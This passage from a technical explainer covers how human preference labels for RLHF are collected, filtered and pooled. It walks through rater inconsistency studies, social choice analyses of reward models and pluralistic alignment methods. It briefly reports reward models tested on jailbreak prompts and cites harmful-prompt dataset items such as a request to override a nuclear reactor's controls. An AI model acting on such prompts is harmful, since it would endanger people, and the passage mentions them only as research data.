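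Their first dataset, PRISM, contains scores that people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent, which applied to 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different answers differently, which is not inconsistent.

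For the strictest comparison, the researchers kept 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the cases show how much ratings can vary but not how often they do.

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people recruited through Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan that involved suppressing a reactor's automatic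 shutdown.

Large swings were much more common for the reactor pair (24%) and a pair about finding software vulnerabilities (22%) than for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Raters may have lacked the technical knowledge to see that the requests were equivalent. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, so raters may also have seen differences that the researchers did not.

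### How many harm verdicts change

Detailed results from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm verdict on 11.3% of the PluriHarms prompts, rather than the 18.6% they report. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, although the paper does not explain it and the 11 changes came from keeping the inconsistent raters, not filtering them out.

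The average ratings of the two halves differ by over 13 points, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. The paper's abstract also gives the full difference as the shift caused by filtering.

Even 11.3% is probably too high for ordinary training data. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, aiming 64% at the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the verdict. The simulation also did not test a randomly chosen half of the raters for comparison, which would have shown how many verdicts change simply because the pool is smaller.

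There is a further problem with the way Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency here. They did not use repeated questions. They took each rater's scores on prompts about one theme, such as child harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from random groups of the same rater's scores}}$$

But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater can look less consistent for making a sensible distinction. For example, a rater who gives 10 to a prompt asking how to protect children online and 95 to one asking how to exploit them adds more to the variance within the theme than a rater who gives both 95.

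Raters who scored as less consistent also tended to judge prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency makes the labels more permissive. The correlation could also come partly from the measure itself, if stricter raters appear consistent because they give high scores to almost everything within a theme. Either way, the filter removes permissive raters more often than strict ones.

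Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms reflects who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Raters' traits, alone and in combination, explained about 7% of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict their inconsistency measure, so the filter would not single out a demographic group, though it could still remove an opinion.

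### When several answers are acceptable

In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues showed participants in Malaysia three AI answers to each prompt and let them mark any number as acceptable, instead of making them choose between the answers. The prompts were mostly on contested local topics. Their example of a question with two valid answers is the year of Malaysia's independence, since the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

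The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. A forced choice would have hidden this, because it always produces a winner. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss will always produce a majority, and be unanimous a quarter of the time.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If those acceptances had fallen at random, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. When the researchers required all three people to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one such answer, compared with about 18% by chance. These figures show that people were willing to accept most answers, but not that they had different outlooks.

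Participants' written reasons are evidence that both answers in a pair can be good. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and gave coherent reasons for doing so. The sample is too small, and the topics too sensitive, to estimate how often ordinary training pairs contain two good answers.

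### Errors that raters share

Raters can also agree on a wrong judgement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error.

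Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores from a different group of raters, at 0.68. That correlation alone cannot show whether confidence raises the scores or better answers sound more confident.

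In another experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with the errors that a separate group of raters had marked. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because raters gave the lower score to a deliberately mismatched answer over 97% of the time. Checking facts takes longer than noticing tone. The researchers' own checks were not a neutral standard, and the models date from 2023, but the result is a clear reason not to treat agreement among raters as proof of accuracy.

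Working conditions could produce another shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. They propose an audit and a pilot study but report no data showing that the effect occurs. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and that less of it comes from comparing answers.

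If raters' moods vary independently around a stable preference, the effects largely average out over many labels, but a lasting shift does not. Suppose 73% of raters prefer X under normal conditions but only 55% do under strain, and half the labels come from strained raters. The combined share is 64%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions makes that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 73%.

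### What the remedies cost

Repeating questions is the cheapest way to check a rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, but this gives only a rough estimate of consistency. With 20 repeats, a rater who matches their own earlier choices 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%. Repeats help to find raters who are guessing, but not those who misread the guidelines the same way each time or always trust a confident tone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by their consistency makes reward models better.

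Developers can collect several labels per pair and take the majority choice. If each rater independently finds the better answer 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. However, the developer has to buy three or five times as many labels or cover fewer prompts. The benefit disappears when raters share an error. If a confident tone misleads 60% of them, a majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time, and a larger panel will be wrong even more often. Where raters' values differ, extra labels mainly make it clearer which view the majority holds. They also show which pairs are contested if the developer keeps the individual votes.

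Some developers drop contested pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement and has about 10,000 pairs, compared with the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues analysed. This filtering is imprecise when each pair has only a few labels. Suppose a developer collects three labels per pair and keeps only unanimous results. Raters who are right 84% of the time would fail to be unanimous on about 40% of pairs, so the developer would discard many pairs in which one answer is clearly better. About 41% of pairs on which people split 73 to 27 would get unanimous labels, so the developer would keep them. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref concerned refusals, so dropping contested pairs would also remove evidence about when and how a model should refuse. The reward model would still have to score such answers, based on what it had learned from easier cases.

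Reliability weighting keeps every pair but gives some raters more influence. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues add a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each rater $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(X \succ Y) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(X) - r(Y))\big)$$

Training learns the trust values and the reward together. A rater who usually agrees with the learned reward gets a positive value, and one who seems to choose at random gets a value near zero. One who consistently disagrees gets a negative value, which reverses the meaning of their choices. The method needs a record of who gave each label, but no extra labels. It would work well against the contractor who deliberately picked the worst output, because reversing that contractor's choices gives useful information.

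Someone with opposite values can produce the same pattern. If the 27 raters who chose Y have a trust value of −1, their votes count in favour of X, and a split of 73 to 27 becomes 100 to 0. A person who dissents on only a few topics is more likely to get a low positive value, and so lose influence on every topic. The method also depends on a reliable majority, because reversing the reward and every trust value together fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues report that it found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests with such a majority. They tested it on synthetic data and simulated control tasks, not on language models, and made some of the experts adversarial by design, so the tests don't measure what happens to a legitimate minority.

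Developers can reduce this risk by basing each rater's weight on how consistently they answer repeated questions instead of how much they agree with other raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose. A dissenter who keeps giving the same answer would then keep full weight. A consistent saboteur would too, so developers would need another way to catch saboteurs, such as asking questions with known answers.

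## What happens to disagreement when judgements are pooled

A reward model gives each answer a single score, however the developer chooses and weights the raters, so training has to resolve their disagreements. Engineers usually describe this as statistical estimation, in which each rater gives a noisy reading of the same underlying quality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when raters want different things, fitting the score also amounts to counting votes. Researchers can then use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to work out which answers win and whose preferences count for less.

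### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against all the other answers.

The proof is short. Take one prompt, let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who choose $y$ over $z$, and count each answer as drawing with itself. The Bradley–Terry loss is at its lowest when, for every answer $y$,

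$$\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z}P(y\succ z)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $y$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

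The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that every answer can receive any score, independently of the others, and that a small penalty keeps the scores finite when one answer always wins. A real reward model learns from limited data and uses one network to score every answer, so the loss favours the Borda count ranking, but the trained network may rank answers differently.

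Suppose 55% of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while 45% rank B first, C second and A third:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

Answer A is the first choice of most raters, so it beats every other answer head to head, but B gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with C. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do. The fit reproduces each answer's total wins but gets the results of individual pairs wrong.

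If the developer removes C from the data, A comes out ahead of B by ln(55/45), or 0.20, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

There is a case for choosing B, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Critics reply that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. C's role is harder to defend, because it decides the result even though it is nobody's first choice.

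### How training differs from an election

In an election, somebody fixes the list of candidates before anyone votes. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out this difference and several others:

| | Election | Training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Every possible prompt and answer, of which raters see a sample |
| Voters | A fixed group, who often rank every candidate | Raters who may not represent the public, each comparing a few pairs |
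| Result | One winner, or a short list | A score for any answer, including answers nobody has rated |
| Test of the result | Stated principles, or how much voters benefit | How well the scores carry over to new prompts and answers |

Raters see only a sample of answers, so whoever generates the answers has some control over the result. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version of the Borda theorem, in which an answer's score depends on its chance of beating another answer drawn from the same source. In the example, B does 45 percentage points better than A against C and 5 points worse against A or B, so B outranks A whenever C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers.

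This is more likely to matter with language models, because they can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. If C starts at 5% of the sample and a dozen paraphrases of it raise that share to 15%, the order of A and B reverses. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near neighbours.

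Voters in an election also all answer the same question, which raters may not. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

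| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

When the data left out the question each rater was answering, the combined model kept most of the first model's skill at judging helpfulness but lost much of the second's caution. Any method that produces one score has to compromise between these two aims, so the experiment is not evidence against Borda count in particular.

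### Principles that the standard fit breaks

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, which are principles that any acceptable rule should follow. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard fit against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the final ranking places the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists.

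The fit violates the second axiom in the example with A, B and C. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the rule should return the ranking A, B, C, but the fit returns B, A, C.

Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality, but a reward model may not, because its scores for different answers depend on the same parameters. Ge and colleagues studied a simple reward model that scores each answer with a weighted sum of its features.

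Suppose the features are detail and politeness. The first answer has 1.8 units of detail and 1 of politeness, the second has 1 of each, and the third has neither. All raters give politeness a weight of 1. Detail has a weight of 1 for 70% of them and −2 for the other 30%. The larger group then ranks the answers first, second, third, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits 70 to 30. The best fit puts the second answer's score halfway between the other two. Because that answer has more than half of the first one's detail, its score can be halfway only if politeness has a negative weight. The fitted weights are 0.72 for detail and −0.14 for politeness. Given two equally detailed answers, the reward model therefore scores the less polite one higher, although every rater would choose the other.

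Comparisons between answers that differ only in politeness would help in this case, but they would not always prevent the failure, because Ge and colleagues prove that it can occur even when every rater has ranked every answer in the data. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses.

It is unclear how much this matters for large reward models, which learn their own features and are not limited to weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with confirming the failures this year, and Halpern and colleagues report that their result covers richer kinds of reward model. Human raters also rarely agree completely. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) contends that Pareto optimality and the weighted-sum assumption are more realistic for systems in which the voters are a few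 written principles rather than people. For human feedback, the theorem mainly shows that a guarantee for the voting rule may not hold for the network that approximates it.

### Taking the majority first

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose training only on the majority's choice for each pair. Each comparison then counts as a full win or a full loss, so the fitted model ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. A would still come first if C were removed.

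The change restores pairwise majority consistency and two related principles. One is that an answer should come first overall if more than half of the raters rank it first. The other, Condorcet consistency, is that an answer should come first if it beats every other answer head to head. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce their labels to a majority vote, though to remove noise.

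The Copeland rule treats a 55% majority like a unanimous one, so it discards the evidence that A is divisive and C is clearly worse than B. It also doesn't solve the politeness problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if the score is a weighted sum of features, any rule that uses only majorities must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They designed a more elaborate version of the Copeland rule that satisfies both axioms.

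Xiao and colleagues also use their result to explain why ordinary RLHF works well. Most pairs in practice have only one label, so the data already consist of full wins and losses, and the standard fit follows the Copeland rule. But the theorem only guarantees that the scores agree with the recorded labels, which may not match what most people want. If people split 55 to 45 between A and B, a single rater's label records the minority's choice 45% of the time. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts at once, and across those prompts the single labels will again split about 55 to 45.

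### Voting against one's real preference

Under Borda count, raters can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the example, the 55% who prefer A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit this long-known weakness.

More than 35 of every 100 raters would have to lie to change this result, and they would need to know to promote C. Dai and Fleisig consider such lying less of a problem in RLHF than in elections, because RLHF has so many possible answers and produces a set of scores instead of one winner. They cite research on classifiers, a simpler kind of model, in which about 10% of the raters had to coordinate to change the output substantially.

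Both arguments are theoretical. A contractor who sees isolated pairs and must follow the company's guidelines has little to gain from voting tactically. An organised group of users with a political aim has more reason to try, and can do so through a feedback button.

### What noisy choices reveal

Honest votes can also favour the answer that gives less satisfaction on average, because some people care more than others. Suppose 60% of users get 1 unit of satisfaction from answer A and none from B, while 40% get 10 units from B and none from A. The average satisfaction is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

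Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but removes information that poorer students need to work out how to afford college.

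The result changes if people choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Someone who slightly prefers A picks A 73% of the time (σ(1)), while someone who strongly prefers B picks B almost every time. A wins about 44% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.73), so B gets the higher score.

People with weak preferences are less consistent, so their votes partly cancel out. This inconsistency therefore reflects how strongly people feel, and a developer who removes it may lose that information. If every rater judged the pair five times and the developer kept only each rater's most frequent choice, that choice would be A for 88% of those who slightly prefer A. A would then win 53% of the comparisons and get the higher score again.

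This works only when inconsistency comes from not caring much. The raters who gave very different harm scores to similar requests about nuclear reactors may have cared a lot but misunderstood the technical details. The noise also stops being informative once preferences are fairly strong. If the 60% got 3 units from A instead of 1, they would choose it 95% of the time, and A would win 57% of the comparisons even though B's average would still be more than twice as high, at 4 against 1.8.

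Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned ranking follows average satisfaction if people's differences from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Information about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other information. No method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

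The researchers also show what Borda count measures instead. If people always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile positions in each person's ranking. Ranking an answer first therefore counts the same whether a person finds it slightly better than the rest or far better. In a synthetic test, the researchers took the highest-valued fifth of the options and made each worth twice as much to half of the users and nothing to the other half. The average values stayed the same, but the learned scores followed Borda count and ranked these divisive options lower. The researchers acknowledge that this can be useful protection, because a model that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

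### How much satisfaction pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a single number. They give each person $i$ a satisfaction $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that this person chooses between two answers with probability

$$P_i(y\succ z)=\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big)$$

The number $\eta$ describes how reliably people act on their preferences, and has nothing to do with the KL weight β. When $\eta$ is 1, someone with the strongest possible preference follows it 73% of the time. When $\eta$ is 10, they almost never fail to. A method's distortion is then

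$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{average satisfaction under the best possible policy}}{\text{average satisfaction under the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means users lose no satisfaction, and a distortion of 5 means they could end up with a fifth of what was available.

Dividing every satisfaction value by 10 and setting $\eta$ to 10 makes the second example fit this scheme. B then wins, and users lose no satisfaction. If people become more reliable and $\eta$ rises above about 16, A wins and users get 15% of the satisfaction B would have given them.

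Average satisfaction is a debatable goal. It assumes that one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's. It also counts giving everyone 2 units of satisfaction and giving half the users 3 and the other half 1 as equally good, as Halpern and colleagues note, though many people would prefer the equal split. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that some users are better off under the RLHF policy than under the policy with the best average.

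Gölz and colleagues compare Nash learning from human feedback with RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies rather than scoring answers. The policy whose answer more people would choose wins, and the method looks for a policy that no rival can beat on average. In the first example, that policy would always write A. Nash learning can also handle a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match such preferences, but Nash learning can produce a policy that gives each of the three answers some of the time.

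For large values of $\eta$, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference policy | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee possible, with one comparison per user | η/2 | η/2 |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between η and η²/4 | Can grow exponentially with η, or without any bound |

The exact value behind η/2 is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

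which is 1.08 when $\eta$ is 1 and 5.0 when it is 10. The square of this expression is the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit, so the corresponding figures are 1.17 and 25.

The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The chance of choosing an answer rises fastest when the gap in satisfaction is zero and then levels off, so strong preferences add less to the average vote than their strength warrants. If the chance rose in a straight line with the gap, the average vote would reveal the average gap. The formula is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its average slope between no preference and the strongest possible one.

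An example shows why no method can do better when each user makes only one comparison. With $\eta$ at 10, suppose 4.8% of people get full satisfaction from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 95.2% get nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. Every pair then splits 50–50, because many weak preferences balance a few strong ones. The special answer gives five times as much satisfaction on average as any other, but nothing in the data identifies it.

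These are worst cases, and the size of the loss depends heavily on $\eta$. Hosking and colleagues' raters recognised mismatched answers about 97% of the time. If people recognised the largest possible gap in satisfaction just as reliably, $\eta$ would be about 3.5, and the worst case would be about 1.8 for Nash learning and at most 3.4 for RLHF without a KL limit. This is a rough guide, because those raters were scoring the quality of answers, not their own satisfaction.

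Measured losses can be smaller still. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. On average, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that can serve groups differently. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible answers to a prompt, so these figures do not carry over directly to chatbots.

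### The dispute over sampling

The exponential result, the most alarming in the table, depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the reference policy generates.

Gölz and colleagues prove it with three answers, D, E and F. Set $\eta$ to 10 and suppose that 999 of every 1,000 people get 1 from F, 0.1 from D and nothing from E. The remaining person gets 1 from E and nothing from the other two. D's average is about 0.1, which is 100 times E's. Suppose also that nearly every comparison involves F, so the scores of D and E depend on how each does against F. Both almost always lose, but E's one supporter gives it slightly more wins than D, so the reward model ranks E above D.

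This would do no harm if the model could write F, which has the highest score and the highest average. But suppose the reference policy almost never writes F, and the KL limit stops training from changing that. The choice is then between D and E, and RLHF picks the one that is 100 times worse. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the policies within the limit with each other.

For E to outscore D in this example, F has to appear in the comparisons about 550 times as often as D and E together, even though the model hardly ever writes F. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

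Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address that case in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. They find that when the two sources match, its distortion is at most a constant multiple of $\eta$, which is the best any method can guarantee, apart from the constant. When the sources differ, the distortion in a representative case is roughly $\eta$ times $B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in one source and in the other. Logarithms grow slowly, so a hundredfold mismatch gives a $B$ of only 4.6. They therefore describe the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

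The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their theorems are compatible. The first paper shows that RLHF can fail badly when any mismatch is allowed, and the reply shows that it cannot when the mismatch is limited. The reply is a good answer to the claim that varied preferences alone make RLHF break down. However, no method can avoid a loss of roughly η/2 with one comparison per user, and the reply does not show that developers keep the mismatch small.

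In the standard procedure, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the reference policy writes the answers that raters compare, so those answers match the policy's own output at first. They may not match if a developer reuses old comparisons or trains with DPO on a public dataset of answers from other companies' models.

How a developer pairs the answers also matters. The reply's guarantee covers a single source of answers, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. Their example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. It shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so a model's position depends partly on which opponents it has faced.

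## Methods that keep differences between raters

A better voting rule still produces one ranking of answers, and people who lose every vote get nothing from it. Suppose that 80 of 100 users want detailed answers and 20 want brief ones. A model can write a detailed answer, a brief one, or a compromise that opens with a short summary. The two groups score them as follows:

| Answer | The 80 | The 20 | Average |
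|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brief | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The detailed answer has the highest average and wins every vote by 80 to 20. Researchers have proposed several methods that keep more of the raters' disagreement in training. The methods differ in what the developer has to record about each rater, and some don't help the 20 who vote against the detailed answer.

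### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in the same paper as their proof of the Borda result. The method changes only the reward model's output. The model still learns from the same anonymous comparisons, but it gives each answer a range of possible scores, described for instance by a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single number.

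The detailed answer's scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, while the compromise's have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0. A cautious developer can subtract one standard deviation from each mean. The detailed answer then gets 4 and the compromise 6, so the compromise ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this kind of cautious scoring on Anthropic's mixed data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and it made the combined reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

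The spread shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who is on which side. Careless rating can also widen it. Cautious scoring also lowers the score of any divisive answer, including the one the minority likes best. The brief answer's score, for example, falls from 2 to −2.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, borrow a principle from social choice theory: a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. Their objective is

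$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]\Big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of groups and $r_u$ is a separate reward model for group $u$. If the KL penalty is small, the best policy in the example always writes the compromise, because its lowest score is 6 and the other two answers each have a lowest score of 0. Average satisfaction falls from 8 to 6. If no compromise were available, the best policy would write the detailed answer half the time and the brief one the other half, giving each group 5 on average.

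The method requires a record of which rater made each choice, but not of which group the rater belongs to. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the language model to raise that group's score.

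Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the two groups were the same size, an ordinary reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. On one set of preferences, the max-min model beat the original language model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on the ten-to-one data beat it 55% and 45% of the time.

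That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers seem to have trained the max-min model on groups of equal size. An ordinary model trained on equal groups had win rates of 56% and 52%. On the other two sets of preferences, its lower score was about one point below the max-min model's in one case and about three points below in the other. Each test used 50 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. The experiments also had only two groups with clearly opposed tastes, which are much easier to separate than real raters.

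The paper also proves an "impossibility result" for ordinary RLHF. Compared with a model trained for one group alone, the shared model leaves that group worse off by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller and its tastes more unusual. Max-min training spreads this loss across groups but can't remove it, because it also produces a single model for everyone. In the example, each group gets 6 but could have had 10 from its own model.

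The groups' scores are also hard to compare because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all of the minority's scores would fit their choices equally well. The minority would then get 10 from the detailed answer, 16 from the compromise and 20 from the brief one. The majority would look worst off whatever the model wrote, and max-min training would choose the detailed answer. The comparisons alone don't determine what counts as zero for each group, so a developer has to decide.

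*MPO* (2025) adds two practical objections. Training several reward models is expensive, and trying to satisfy competing objectives can make training unstable.

A less drastic option is to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the average subject to that guarantee. If the minority must get at least 3, the best policy in the example writes the detailed answer half the time and the compromise the other half. The majority then gets 8 and the minority 3, for an average of 7. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that guaranteeing a minimum amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

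The paper also tests floors on the choices of 2,387 real raters. Under both ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average, some raters did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A floor prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. The calculation treats each person's preferences as a weighted sum of 15 features, so a floor protects only the preferences that those features capture.

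### A few weights per person

Sorting people into groups ignores anyone in between. Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) instead learns a small number of scoring functions that all raters share, plus a set of weights for each rater. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives the details. Rater $n$'s reward for an answer is

$$r_n(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\,v_k(x,y)$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the shared functions and $w_{n,k}$ is the weight that rater $n$ gives to function $k$. Training fits the functions and the weights together by minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but with each rater's own reward in place of a common one. In the original version, a person's weights are positive and add up to one.

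The two columns of scores in the example can serve as the shared functions. Someone who weights the majority's column at 0.9 and the minority's at 0.1 would give the detailed answer 9, the compromise 6 and the brief answer 1. Someone with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would give them 5.5, 6 and 4.5, and so prefer the compromise. A method that sorted this person into one of the two groups would predict the wrong favourite.

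For a new user, the developer only has to estimate the weights. According to Freedman, earlier research found that ten comparisons can be enough. However, changing the weights can't account for a taste that none of the shared functions captures, and it is not always clear what the functions measure.

Variational preference learning, which has a similar aim, uses a neural network to summarise a few of a person's past choices as a short list of numbers, with an allowance for uncertainty. The reward model takes this list as an extra input when scoring an answer. The scores can then depend on people's tastes in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows, but the numbers are harder to interpret.

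Both methods describe individuals, so a developer who wants one model for everybody has to combine the results. Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models. The language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. She mainly uses instant-runoff voting because it prevents paraphrases of one answer from splitting its support. This rule repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. The developer can update the jury as public values change by fitting weights for new people without changing the shared functions. Freedman tested the system on simulated people from different centuries and found that the voting rule and the make-up of the jury could both change the result substantially.

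### Changing how votes count

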